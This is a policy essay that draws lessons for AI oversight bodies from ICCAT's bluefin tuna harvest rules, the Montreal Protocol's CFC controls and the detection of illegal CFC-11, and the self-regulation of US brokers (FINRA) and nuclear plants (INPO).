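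The amended text, ICCAT (2023), begins with the members' goals. Each stock should have at least a 60% chance of being healthy and not overfished, and no more than a 15% chance of falling below a danger line set at 40% of the breeding stock that supports the maximum yield. Within those bounds, catches should be as high as possible without varying too much. Scientists cannot calculate how much risk is acceptable, so the members had to choose these numbers.

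The scientists then tested candidate rules on a computer. They built 48 versions of the fishery, each with different assumptions about things like how fast the fish breed, and ran each version 48 times over thirty years, for a total of 2,304 simulated histories per candidate. A rule had to do well across the set, so the members did not first have to agree on which version was true. The danger-line test covers only years 11 to 30, because some versions begin with a depleted stock that no rule could rebuild at once. That is reasonable, but it means the 15% figure does not cover the first ten years.

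The rule the members chose uses five measures of abundance for the eastern area, including aerial surveys, a count of larvae in the Mediterranean, and catch rates from traps and Japanese longline boats. The scientists rescale each measure to average 1 over a period when it looked stable, then combine the measures into a weighted average that gives steadier ones more weight. The larval survey gets about 24% of the weight and an aerial survey around the Balearic Islands about 16%. They then average the last three years so that one bad year cannot halve the limit. If the combined measure was 1.0, 1.0 and 0.4 in those years, the rule would use 0.8.

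Call this smoothed index J. In the normal range the eastern limit is

limit = a × C × J/J₂₀₁₇,

where C is the eastern catch in 2020, J₂₀₁₇ is the index in 2017, and a is a constant that the scientists tuned in the simulations. If a is 1 and the index stands where it did in 2017, the limit equals the 2020 catch. If the index falls by a tenth, so does the result. This is the constant-fraction policy from QuantEcon's lecture, with one addition. When the index drops below a set threshold, the formula takes a smaller and smaller fraction, which gives a depleted stock more room to recover.

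A damping factor then shrinks the difference between this result and the previous limit. After that, the eastern limit may rise by no more than 20% or fall by no more than 35% in each three-year cycle, and it stays the same if the change would be less than 1,000 tonnes. If the old limit is 40,000 tonnes, a damped result of 52,000 gives a new limit of 48,000, a result of 20,000 gives 26,000, and a result of 40,800 changes nothing. After a full 35% cut, the limit would need three maximum increases to rise above its starting level.

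For the first cycle, however, the members limited any cut to 10%. On the western side, the scientists tripled the weight of three of the five measures to avoid a steep drop in the expected limit in the 2030s. The simulations were meant to check that such choices stayed within the agreed risks, but they are still choices about who bears a cut and when. The bargaining now took place earlier, before anyone knew what the next measurements would be.

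The testing would be the hardest part to copy for AI. Tuna scientists could simulate 48 plausible versions of the fishery because they know roughly how tuna grow, breed and die. Nobody has an equally tested model of how accidents depend on which AI systems developers release.

### When the formula no longer fits

ICCAT (2022) required members to follow a protocol for exceptional circumstances that did not yet exist. They added it a year later. Scientists now check every year whether conditions have moved outside those they simulated. One warning sign is a combined index outside the range that held 95% of the simulated values. Others are missing data (for example, three of the ten measures for the two areas in one year), a catch 20% or more above the limit, and new research that would meaningfully change the advice.

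When a warning sign appears, the formula stays in force while the scientists judge whether it is still safe to use. If they think it is not, they give the members other options. If they advise that a stock is declining and needs action, but the members cannot agree on what to do, the limit for that area falls by 10% the next year.

This automatic 10% cut when members can't agree is a better default than a full stop or the old limit, because stalling now reduces every member's catch without closing a fishery. But 10% may not be enough. Suppose the scientists recommend cutting a limit of 48,403 tonnes by 30%, to about 33,900. If a member blocks the decision, the limit falls only to about 43,600, so a country that cares mainly about next year's catch would still rather stall.

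There is also less independent checking than before. The rule frees scientists from giving advice on the limit every year, so they will carry out full assessments less often, according to the ICCAT scientists' summary of the western stock. The next full assessment was due in 2026 or 2027. The members and the scientists must also review the rule by 2028 and every six years after that.

### Shares are still a matter for bargaining

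The formula's first eastern limit was 40,570 tonnes a year for 2023 to 2025, according to an ICCAT (2022) press release. The current limit, for 2026 to 2028, is 48,403 tonnes a year, an increase of 19.3%, just inside the cap.

The formula sets a total catch but does not divide it among members. Agreement on the current limit and the new quotas followed "long and intense discussions" (ICCAT, 2025). Europêche, which represents EU fishing companies, complained that members had spent nearly all of the 2025 meeting on bluefin and neglected other pressing issues.

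World Fishing (2025) reports that the EU's new quota is 25,164 tonnes, up by 3,661. That works out to about 52% of the eastern limit, down from about 53%. At its old share, the EU would have received roughly 490 tonnes more. Norway's share rose. Because the total limit grew, the members could reallocate shares while the largest of them still gained fish. The formula has produced two limits so far, both increases, so it is not yet known whether the members will accept a cut.

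### What came of the recommendations

The members never suspended the eastern fishery, and they still carry over unused quota, as Norway's figures for 2026 show. They did adopt much of the panel's advice on monitoring, and they began to review each member's compliance every year. Progress on some of the other recommendations was very slow. According to ICCAT (2009), a working group planned to review the panel's recommendations and suggest which ones the members should address. According to ICCAT's later notes, the group did not consider each recommendation systematically, and no formal mechanism tracked progress. The members agreed on new treaty text only in 2018, ten years after the panel's review.

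A second panel judged ICCAT more favourably. In *Report of the Second Independent Performance Review*, Spencer, Maguire and Molenaar (2016) found that ICCAT had put right both the state of eastern bluefin and the conduct of the fishery. The panel was not as independent as it could have been, since Maguire had sat on the first panel and John Spencer had led the EU's delegation in tuna commissions. It still criticised members for delaying necessary decisions to seek consensus when they could have voted. It also found poor management of bigeye tuna and marlin, and too little monitoring at sea for most stocks other than eastern bluefin.

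This time the members set up a group to follow up on the recommendations, with a table that gives a responsible body and a timeframe for each. An AI body could easily copy this improvement from the start, but it does not force anyone to act. Down To Earth's *Atlantic tuna commission agrees on shark finning rules* (2026) reports that in November 2026 ICCAT's compliance committee found widespread gaps in how members report the sharks they catch and discard. Stricter measures would come in 2027 at the earliest. At the same meeting, according to Europa Press' *España mejora opciones de Pesca en el Atlántico con alzas de capturas*, the members agreed on further controls for bluefin, the fishery they already watched most closely.

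The contrast between bluefin and the other stocks suggests that the first review had its effect mostly through people outside the commission. The panel could not force any member to reduce its catch, and the members ignored its main demand within months. But ICCAT had chosen the panel itself, so members could not easily dismiss the findings as campaigners' exaggeration, and governments considering a trade ban could cite them. Sharks and marlin also had critics, but the fleets depended less on exporting them for income. A review of an AI body would probably need readers able to apply similar pressure, such as large customers or a regulator with the power to block sales, and they would need to see the full review.

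## Revising limits on a harmful product: the Montreal Protocol

ICCAT's members made their deepest cut to the bluefin quota when another treaty threatened their trade, and any member could opt out of a decision by objecting to it. The governments that negotiated the Montreal Protocol included trade restrictions from the start and gave members no way to opt out when the others tightened an existing limit. Because chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), unlike tuna, did not need to be conserved, members never had to work out a sustainable yield and could lower the limit to zero.

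Manufacturers used CFCs in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam. The gases are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. The ozone layer absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) took effect in January 1989 and now has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations.

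A tonne of CFC does the same damage wherever it escapes, and the damage builds up because the gases last for decades. One country's cut can therefore offset another's excess, as with the fishing fleets but not the five AI developers in the earlier calculation.

### Counting chemicals by the damage they do

Governments cannot measure what leaks from every refrigerator, but they can count what factories make and what crosses the border. The treaty therefore limits production and also "consumption", which means

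consumption = production + imports − exports.

Under *Article 3* of the treaty, published by the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), each government multiplies the tonnage of each chemical by its ozone-depleting potential, then adds up the results. This potential is the damage a tonne does compared with a tonne of CFC-11. UNEP's *Annex A* gives CFC-11 a weight of 1.0, CFC-113 a weight of 0.8 and halon-1301, a gas for putting out fires, a weight of 10. UNEP's *Annex C* gives HCFC-22, one of the chemicals that replaced CFCs, a weight of only 0.055, so about 18 tonnes of it count the same as one tonne of CFC-11.

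Suppose a country makes 1,000 tonnes of CFC-11 and 500 tonnes of CFC-113, imports 200 tonnes of CFC-113 and exports 300 tonnes of CFC-11. CFC-11 has a weight of 1 and CFC-113 a weight of 0.8, so the country's weighted production is 1,000 + 400 = 1,400 tonnes, its imports are 160 and its exports are 300. Its consumption is therefore 1,260. To meet a limit of 1,000, the government can cut 260 tonnes of CFC-11, 325 tonnes of CFC-113, or some of each, whichever is cheapest. It cannot offset the excess by cutting halons, because they are in a separate group with its own limit.

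Under UNEP's *Article 2*, one party may also transfer part of its production allowance to another, provided their combined production stays within the limits and they notify the secretariat.

The weights are estimates, and members can revise them. Chemists could at least base them on reactions they can study in a laboratory. Weighted permits for computing power would need a similar scale, and someone would have to decide how many hours of routine office work carry the same risk as one hour of autonomous hacking.

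### Tightening a limit and adding a chemical

Members must review the controls at least every four years. UNEP's *Article 6* requires them to convene expert panels at least a year before each review, and the panels have a year to report. According to *Assessment Panels*, UNEP set up the first four panels in 1988 to cover science, environmental effects, technology and economics. The technology and economics panels later merged. Their work matters as much as the atmospheric science, because members want to know how soon users could switch to an alternative before they vote to ban a substance.

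*International AI Institutions*, a literature survey, lists the science panel as a common model for a new AI institution but also reports some doubts about copying such panels. Researchers who study digital technologies often cannot get the data they need. Governments had assessed climate science together for almost two decades before they formalised a panel on it, and scientists agree much less about some AI risks.

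If the experts' findings justify a tighter limit on a chemical that the treaty already covers, the parties can adopt an adjustment. The secretariat circulates the proposal at least six months before the meeting. The parties first try to reach consensus. If that fails, they can adopt the adjustment by a two-thirds vote of those voting, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others voting. It then binds every party, even those that voted against it, without new ratification. Unless the parties choose another date, it takes effect six months after the UN formally notifies them. For example, the parties adopted a set of adjustments in Vienna on December 7, 1995, and the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) gives August 5, 1996, as the date when most of them took effect for all parties.

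This procedure greatly tightened the treaty's limits on CFCs. In the 1987 version of UNEP's *Article 2*, consumption had to fall to 80% of its 1986 level from mid-1993 and to 50% from mid-1998. In the current version of UNEP's *Article 2A*, the limit is 25% of the 1986 level from 1994 and zero from 1996. A developed country that consumed 10,000 weighted tonnes in 1986 could have consumed 8,000 in 1996 under the original timetable, but under the revised one it was allowed none, apart from exempted uses.

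The original timetable was unusual in making the cut to 50% the default if the parties deadlocked. The cut would go ahead unless two thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two thirds of the members' total consumption, decided otherwise. A country that disliked the cut therefore gained nothing by stalling, because stopping it required a large majority.

The voting rule for adjustments has changed too. In 1987 the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the members' total consumption, so the heaviest users could block a change by voting together. The present rule replaces that test with the two separate majorities, much like the double majority in Clayoquot Sound. If 110 developing countries and 40 others vote, an adjustment needs 100 votes, including at least 21 from the other 40, so the developing countries cannot pass one by themselves. An AI body that weighted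 votes by computing power would be closer to the 1987 rule, and its largest developers could probably block any limit aimed at them.

Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which is slower. Two thirds of the parties voting can adopt one, but it binds only the countries that ratify it. Under the standard rule in UNEP's *Article 9*, an amendment takes effect on the ninetieth day after two thirds of the parties have ratified it, though governments can set a different threshold.

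They did so with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which replaced CFCs in many products. HFCs do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. On October 15, 2016, members meeting in Kigali, Rwanda, adopted an amendment to reduce HFCs and required only twenty ratifications for it to take effect. It came into force on January 1, 2019, according to the Canada Treaty Series' *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on substances that deplete the ozone layer* (2019). About 175 parties have accepted it, so more than twenty members still have no obligation to cut HFCs. For HFCs, members switched to weights based on warming.

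An AI body could copy this division. Its members might agree in advance to accept majority votes on how strict an existing safety test should be, but keep the right to refuse a new kind of test. Developers would probably sign that more readily than an open-ended promise. However, new dangers would fall under the slower procedure, and more than two years passed between the vote in Kigali and the first legal obligation.

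### Exemptions, later deadlines and money

In 1996, some patients with asthma still needed inhalers that used CFCs to deliver the drug, and manufacturers needed time to develop and license alternatives. Members had prepared for such cases in 1992 with UNEP's *Decision IV/25*. A use counts as essential only if it is necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society, and no acceptable substitute is technically and economically feasible. Even then, the country must have taken all economically feasible steps to reduce the use and its emissions, and must show that existing or recycled stocks cannot meet the need.

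A government that wants an exemption for CFCs nominates the use at least nine months before the members meet. The technology panel reports at least three months before the meeting on how much the country needs and for how long, and it also considers which earlier exemptions should end. The members then decide. If they cannot agree, the ban applies, so delay hurts the country asking for the exemption. Members were still authorising some CFCs for inhalers in 2014, eighteen years after the general ban in developed countries, but the amounts were limited and each one needed a new decision.

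The treaty also has small allowances for equipment already in use. Under the rules UNEP publishes, developed countries may consume HCFCs at up to 0.5% of their baseline each year until 2030, mainly to service existing refrigerators and air conditioners. A hospital that had built its systems around an AI model might need similar treatment if an oversight body withdrew the model. The treaty's test would be a reasonable starting point, provided somebody other than the hospital or the developer judged whether a substitute existed.

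Under UNEP's *Article 5*, a developing country that used less than 0.3 weighted kilograms per person of the original group of chemicals could delay its compliance by ten years. Its later cuts started from its average consumption in 1995 to 1997 or from 0.3 kilograms per person, whichever was lower. Without the per-person ceiling, a government that knew the baseline years in advance could have raised its consumption in those years to get a larger allowance. AI developers would have the same incentive if members based quotas on use in some future year.

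Richer countries also agreed to finance a Multilateral Fund, which since the early 1990s has covered developing countries' agreed extra costs of switching to other chemicals. Seven developing and seven developed countries sit on its executive committee, making it a kind of co-equal board. In the treaty, the parties accept that developing countries' capacity to comply "will depend upon the effective implementation of the financial co-operation" and on the transfer of technology. If inadequate help leaves a developing country unable to comply, it may notify the secretariat, and the other members may not start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met to consider the matter.

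### Outsiders and members that break the rules

A ban among members could have moved CFC factories to countries outside the treaty. To prevent this, UNEP's *Article 4* required members to stop importing CFCs from non-members from 1990 and to stop exporting to them from 1993. It also provided for bans on products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that joined the treaty but has not accepted the controls on a chemical counts as a non-member for that chemical, which also gives it a reason to ratify amendments.

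A country outside the treaty could still trade with members if they found that it was obeying the controls and had submitted the data to prove it. Duncan Brack, who studied these rules, reports that negotiators later disagreed about whether the trade measures were mainly meant to draw more countries into the treaty or to keep production from moving to countries outside it. Almost every country has joined, partly because of the trade rules and partly because the fund and the ten-year delay made membership attractive.

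Members also considered banning products made with CFCs but not containing them. Electronics factories, for instance, cleaned circuit boards with CFC-113, but a finished radio carried no useful trace of the chemical. Members concluded in 1993 that such a ban was not feasible. Countries that tried to exclude an unapproved AI model would face the same problem. They could block access to the model itself, but a customs officer or a customer would struggle to prove that a piece of software had been made with it.

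Treaty members generally respond to each other's violations by asking questions and setting a timetable. Under UNEP's *Annex II* (1998), any party that doubts another's compliance can write to the secretariat with supporting information, and the secretariat must send a copy to the other party within two weeks. A committee of ten parties examines the case and recommends a response to the full membership. The response can include technical help, a formal caution or the suspension of rights under the treaty.

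Countries can also report their own violations. UNEP's *List of implementation committee recommendations* includes a 2025 case in which Israel disclosed that it had exceeded its 2024 HCFC limit of 1.6 weighted tonnes, equivalent to about 29 tonnes of HCFC-22. The committee noted Israel's explanation and its work on a plan to return to compliance. This mild response probably encourages governments to admit small excesses, but it is less useful when a government does not know about a violation or does not want to know.

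### The CFC-11 that nobody reported

Production of CFC-11 should have ended everywhere by 2010, apart from exempted uses, and governments had reported output close to zero since 2006. The gas stays in the air for about half a century, so scientists expected its concentration to fall slowly for decades.

In May 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that the fall had slowed by about half after 2012. The team used measurements from stations around the world, including one on Mauna Loa in Hawaii. The stations are remote, so the air has mixed by the time it reaches them and no nearby factory can distort the readings.

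Scientists can detect hidden emissions of a gas by measuring its concentration in the atmosphere. Suppose, using round numbers close to the real ones, that the atmosphere holds 5 million tonnes of CFC-11 and 2% of it, or 100,000 tonnes, breaks down each year. Old foam and equipment leak 50,000 tonnes into the air each year, so the total should fall by 50,000 tonnes. If it falls by only 37,000, an extra 13,000 tonnes must have been emitted, unless the gas is breaking down more slowly than scientists believe.

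Montzka's team estimated that annual CFC-11 emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000, or roughly a quarter. The margin was wide partly because shifting winds can also affect the readings. The team suspected that the extra emissions came from eastern Asia, because the difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown and air reaching Mauna Loa carried more CFC-11 together with other industrial gases. Old buildings were releasing CFC-11 too, but faster leaks did not seem able to explain the rise, which suggested new, unreported production.

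Later that year the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using CFC-11. In 2019 a team led by Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol analysed readings from Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan. These stations are close enough to China to record plumes of pollution before they disperse, and the team used wind models to trace the plumes to their source. Emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes a year, mostly from Shandong and Hebei provinces. This rise explained around half of the global increase. The source of the rest was uncertain, because much of the world had no station near enough to detect it.

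Chinese authorities inspected foam companies and shut down illegal producers. The treaty's members asked their panels to investigate and began to look at gaps in the monitoring network. By 2019 global emissions had fallen to about 52,000 tonnes, close to their average for 2008 to 2012, and emissions from eastern China had also dropped back. The timing suggests that enforcement worked, though the publicity may have led some producers to stop before they were inspected.

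The official production data had not revealed the problem. But even with good independent measurements, about five years passed between the start of the rise and its publication. Ozone loss is slow enough that a delay of this length does limited harm, whereas five years of undetected violations by an AI developer would cover several generations of models.

### How far the same conditions hold for AI

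Few companies made CFCs in the 1980s, and the American company DuPont made roughly a quarter of the world's supply. Governments could therefore regulate most of the supply by dealing with a small number of factories. Frontier AI also comes from a handful of developers, but the similarity ends once a developer publishes a model or a thief copies it, because anyone with suitable hardware can then run it.

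Good substitutes made it much easier for members to tighten the limits. The large chemical companies could make many of the replacements themselves, so a ban on the old product created a market for a new one. The change also cost far less than many people had predicted. The replacements had faults too, as the later controls on HCFCs and HFCs show. For some AI tasks, a weaker or more tightly controlled model may serve as a substitute. But customers often pay for the same capability that makes a model dangerous, such as finding flaws in software, and developers would lose the sale if they removed it.

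AI compares least favorably with CFCs on independent measurement. CFCs from every country mix in the same air, where scientists can sample them without anyone's permission. Outsiders can count some of the harm from AI, such as successful hacks, but they often won't be able to tell which model the attackers used, let alone whether its developer had exceeded a limit. An oversight body would have to get most of its evidence from inside the companies, and it would need some other way to catch a company that kept false records.

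## Industries that police themselves: US brokers and nuclear plants

Two American industries pay for their own inspectors. Stockbrokers fund the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes rules for them, examines their records and can expel them. Nuclear power companies fund the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of engineers to grade each plant in private. Proposals for AI oversight often cite both, and an AI standards authority planned in 2026 is modeled on FINRA. Both bodies set conditions for companies rather than dividing a total among them, so they resemble a release gate more than a tuna quota.

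FINRA is an industry-funded regulator, or self-regulatory organisation, supervised by a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). INPO has no such supervisor, but the plants it inspects answer separately to a federal regulator.

### A membership that brokers cannot refuse

Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to belong to FINRA. If membership were voluntary, the firms with the most to hide would have the best reason to leave. FINRA's predecessor, a private association of dealers, began in 1939 and became FINRA in 2007, when it absorbed the regulatory staff of the New York Stock Exchange.

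FINRA's board normally has 22 seats. Eleven go to public governors from outside the securities business, ten to people from the industry, and one to FINRA's chief executive. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, with separate seats for small, medium and large firms. Public governors outnumber industry governors by one, but if the chief executive votes with the industry, the vote is tied. Member firms fund FINRA, mostly through fees based on their revenue, staff numbers and trading.

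FINRA examines each firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often. Its examiners can demand documents and testimony from people in the industry but not from outsiders, and FINRA can bar a broker who refuses. An AI inspector with the same limits could demand answers from a developer but not from the company it rents computers from.

Brokers also find it fairly hard to keep false records, because most trades are recorded by two firms and a false entry at one should conflict with the other's. FINRA's systems processed an average of 716 billion market events a day in 2024, according to its *Key Statistics*. By contrast, a developer's log of what its own AI agents did often has no matching record elsewhere.

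When FINRA's staff bring a contested case, a FINRA hearing officer usually decides it together with two panellists from the industry. The loser can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court.

### Eighteen months to change a rule about second jobs

Under FINRA's Rule 3270, brokers had to tell their firm in writing about almost any paid work elsewhere, and the firm had to review it. In the SEC's *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change* (2026), FINRA describes reports about refereeing or weekend bartending as "white noise". FINRA proposed a new Rule 3290 that would cover only investment-related work, such as selling annuities or crypto assets on the side.

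| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | FINRA publishes a draft for comment |
| January 22, 2026 | FINRA files the rule with the SEC |
| February 3 | The SEC publishes it and allows three weeks for comments |
| March 13 | FINRA agrees to give the SEC until May 4 |
| May 1 | FINRA amends the rule and the SEC opens formal proceedings |
| July 24 | FINRA extends the deadline again, to October 1 |
| September 15 | The SEC approves the rule |

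The steps from filing to May come from the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Instituting Proceedings* (2026), and the July extension from a letter by Goldin (2026), a FINRA lawyer. The approval did not set a date when brokers could stop reporting outside work such as bar shifts, because the rule takes effect only after FINRA announces one, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Approves FINRA’s New “Outside Activities” Rule* (2026).

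The first draft drew more than 200 comments, according to Mondaq's *Once a Private Securities Transaction, Now an Outside Business Activity*, and the version filed with the SEC drew 2,029. Vitek (2026), who responded to them for FINRA, counted 1,939 as copies of four form letters. Two of those forms supported the change and made up 1,813 letters, or 89% of the 2,029, so the total mostly reflects organised letter-writing by supporters.

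Lawyers who represent investors objected that brokers had used unrelated side businesses for fraud, and Massachusetts objected that the new rule relied too much on firms' own interpretation. FINRA kept the narrower scope but added that a firm that puts conditions on a broker's outside work must reasonably supervise them. The side that wanted fewer duties for firms got most of what it asked for. The amended version drew only seven letters, five in favour, according to FINRA (2026).

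If the SEC misses its final deadline, the law treats the rule as approved. This default favors the industry, because its own draft takes effect if the SEC deadlocks or does nothing. FINRA still agreed to give the SEC more time, probably because the SEC might have rejected the rule if rushed.

Eighteen months is tolerable for a rule about second jobs, but an AI body that took that long to revise a safety test might finish after customers had moved to newer models. FINRA can put certain minor changes into effect as soon as it files them, and the SEC then has sixty days to suspend them. That sequence would suit an urgent limit on a model better, provided the supervisor actually reviewed the limit afterwards.

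The SEC can also rewrite FINRA's rules on its own initiative, but a member that requests a change may wait a long time. Orrick's *D.C. Circuit remands SEC’s denial of FINRA arbitration rule challenge* (2026) describes a financial firm that petitioned the SEC in 2021 against three arbitration rules. The SEC denied the petition, and in July 2026 a federal appeals court sent the case back because the agency had not properly explained the denial.

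### Fewer cases, larger totals

FINRA reported that it brought 730 new disciplinary actions in 2024, expelled four firms and barred 182 people. In 2020 it brought 808 actions, expelled two firms and barred 246 people. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland, which counts from FINRA's published reports and gets lower numbers, found 431 actions in 2025, down from 552 the year before. But total sanctions rose 77% to $154 million, according to ThinkAdvisor (2026).

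A few items drove the rise, so it isn't good evidence of tougher enforcement. Fines rose to $75 million but would have fallen 15% without a single $26 million fine, according to Quest CE's *FINRA Enforcement Trends Shift in 2025 Sanctions Study*. Restitution to customers fell 35% to about $15 million, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers*. Subtracting fines and restitution from the total leaves about $64 million in disgorgement, which is profit that wrongdoers have to give up.

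Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose* gives several reasons for the drop in cases: investors complain less when markets are rising, there are fewer brokerage firms, and FINRA seems more willing to let firms fix a problem without punishment. The number of cases alone doesn't show whether brokers behaved better or FINRA searched less for violations. If an AI oversight body reported only its number of penalties, the public would have the same doubt about AI developers and the body itself.

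Small firms have long complained that FINRA picks on them because they cannot afford to fight, according to InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA’s ire* (2026). A regulator that keeps its fines also has an incentive to impose more of them. FINRA says in its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* that its operating budget assumes no income from fines and that its board separately approves any use of the money. The $74.2 million in fines it imposed in 2025 went toward $84.9 million of projects, such as examination software and staff training, and FINRA paid the difference out of reserves and surplus. With lower fines, it would have had to draw more from reserves, so the separation is useful but incomplete.

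FINRA has also had outsiders review its enforcement process. In July 2026, Law360's *FINRA Report Signals Quicker, Clearer Enforcement Ahead* reported that FINRA seemed open to their recommendations, which lawyers thought would give accused firms more transparency and more chances to defend themselves early. Member firms would welcome these changes, but customers might have asked for different ones.

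### Alpine Securities and the power to expel

A firm must belong to FINRA to trade, so expulsion puts it out of business. FINRA's power comes from this threat, and Alpine Securities, a Salt Lake City broker, has spent years challenging that power in court.

AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* traces the case to 2019, when FINRA accused Alpine of charging unreasonable fees and misusing customers' assets. In March 2022, a FINRA panel ordered the firm expelled from the industry, told it to pay customers more than $2.3 million and issued a cease-and-desist order. Alpine sued in October 2022. In April 2023, FINRA opened a fast-track case to expel the firm, saying it had violated the cease-and-desist order more than 35,000 times and taken over $4 million in unreasonable fees.

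Alpine's lawyers argued that FINRA's structure is unconstitutional whether FINRA is public or private. If it is part of the government, its officers were not appointed as the Constitution requires. If it is private, the government cannot let it exercise public power without close supervision.

In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled that FINRA could not expel Alpine before the SEC reviewed the decision. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the judges treated expulsion differently from other penalties because an expelled firm has to close its trading business, and a later victory at the SEC cannot bring it back. All three judges agreed about expulsion but split 2–1 over FINRA's wider authority, according to Sidley's *D.C. Circuit Enjoins FINRA from Expelling Member Before SEC Review* (2024). The Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025, and FINRA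 changed its rules so that fast-track expulsions wait for SEC review.

The remaining claims went back to a trial court, and on April 23, 2026, Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the suit. She rejected seven of the eight claims, mainly because FINRA is a private body whose rules and rulings the SEC can change. The eighth, about the right to a jury, belongs directly in an appeals court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers’ Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026). Alpine's lawyers said they would appeal, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*.

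FINRA's structure has survived, with a narrower power to expel, but other challenges continue. In June 2026 another appeals court rejected a firm owner's claim that FINRA had no authority over him, but raised doubts about penalties imposed without a jury (InvestmentNews, *Court rules firm owner can't dodge FINRA, then flags jury-trial doubts*, 2026). In October a broker asked the Supreme Court to hear a challenge to FINRA's fines (Corso, *Justices Urged To Hear Case Targeting FINRA Enforcement*, 2026).

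Howell's reasoning relies mainly on review by the SEC, which may be weaker than it sounds. Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer for brokers, told Financial Planning that the SEC works from a record that FINRA compiled, which makes its review "symbolic at best". It can also be very slow. The New Civil Liberties Alliance, a campaign group that supports the broker Frank Black, says in *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA’s Illegal ‘Private’ Enforcement Regime* (2026) that FINRA took four years to investigate and penalise him, the SEC took another four to decide his appeal, and a second round took two more, for a total of ten years. The sanctions in dispute were a little more than $70,000.

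An AI company would very likely bring the same constitutional challenge against a private American body that could take its model off the market. Requiring a government review before the body's orders took effect would help the body in court. But the model would stay in use during the review, so the review would have to finish within days.

### Engineers who grade one another's plants

On March 28, 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half of the reactor core melted. A similar valve had stuck eighteen months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where the operators noticed in time, but nobody passed the lesson on to those at Three Mile Island.

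A presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny urged the industry to set higher standards for itself and check that plants met them. The power companies founded INPO before the end of the year, and every company with a nuclear plant joined.

About every two years, a team of INPO staff and engineers on loan from other companies spends roughly two weeks at a plant. They watch shifts, read maintenance records and compare what they find with the best practice elsewhere, which is usually well above the federal minimum. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The engineers on loan take ideas back to their own plants.

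INPO tells each company's chief executive the grades but does not publish them. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes annual meetings where chief executives learned how they compared with their peers. A manager could explain away a letter from the government more easily than a poor grade in front of people who ran the same kind of plant.

The companies also own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. The effect on premiums is probably small next to the cost of an idle plant. A 1,000-megawatt reactor makes 24,000 megawatt-hours a day, worth $960,000 at $40 each. If a bad grade added $500,000 to the yearly premium (an invented figure), the increase would equal about half a day's sales. The surcharge may work mainly by bringing the grade to the attention of a finance director who would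 otherwise never see it.

### One accident that everybody pays for

INPO cannot fine a company or close a plant. Its members cooperate largely because they expect to suffer for one another's accidents. After Three Mile Island, the federal regulator temporarily shut other reactors of the same make, and companies across the country faced new rules and frightened neighbours. Under federal law, if damages from an accident exceed the plant's own insurance, every reactor owner in the country can also owe up to roughly $160 million per reactor, however well it runs its own plants.

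In the calculation with five AI developers, four careful companies could not offset the risk from a careless fifth. The nuclear companies were in the same position, and the shared bill gave the careful ones a reason to fix the careless ones.

INPO's peer pressure still depended on government support. INPO had privately criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent a scathing assessment to the plant's owner, whose top executives left in 1988. Rees regards the threat of NRC action as essential to INPO's influence. The NRC also keeps inspectors at every site, so INPO has never been the only check.

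AI has only some of these conditions. A serious accident at one developer could bring restrictions on all of them, which would give each a reason to care about the others' safety. But most power companies in 1979 were local monopolies, so none could win a neighbour's customers after a meltdown. An AI developer could gain a great deal from a rival's disgrace, and it would give away valuable secrets if it let the rival's engineers watch its staff for two weeks. AI developers also don't share the cost of each other's accidents, and one that fell out with its peers could keep selling. Lawmakers could copy the nuclear industry's cost-sharing fairly directly by making every frontier developer contribute to damages from an accident at any one of them.

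### Did nuclear plants become safer?

American plants have run better since INPO began. A typical reactor had around seven automatic emergency shutdowns in 1980 and about one a year by the early 1990s. Plants produced less than 60% of their maximum output in 1980 and nearly 90% in 2000. Workers' exposure to radiation also fell, and no American power reactor has had another core meltdown.

The absence of US meltdowns since Three Mile Island does not by itself show that reactors became safer, because a single accident gives a poor estimate of the earlier risk. By 1979, American power reactors had run for something like 500 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) and had one meltdown. Since then, about 100 reactors have run for about 45 years, or 4,500 reactor-years, without another. If the old risk really was 1 in 500 per reactor-year and had not changed, the industry should have had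 nine more meltdowns, and the chance of having none would be about 1 in 8,000, so something must have improved. But if Three Mile Island was bad luck and the true risk was always 1 in 3,000, the expected number is 1.5, and the chance of none is about 22% even with no improvement.

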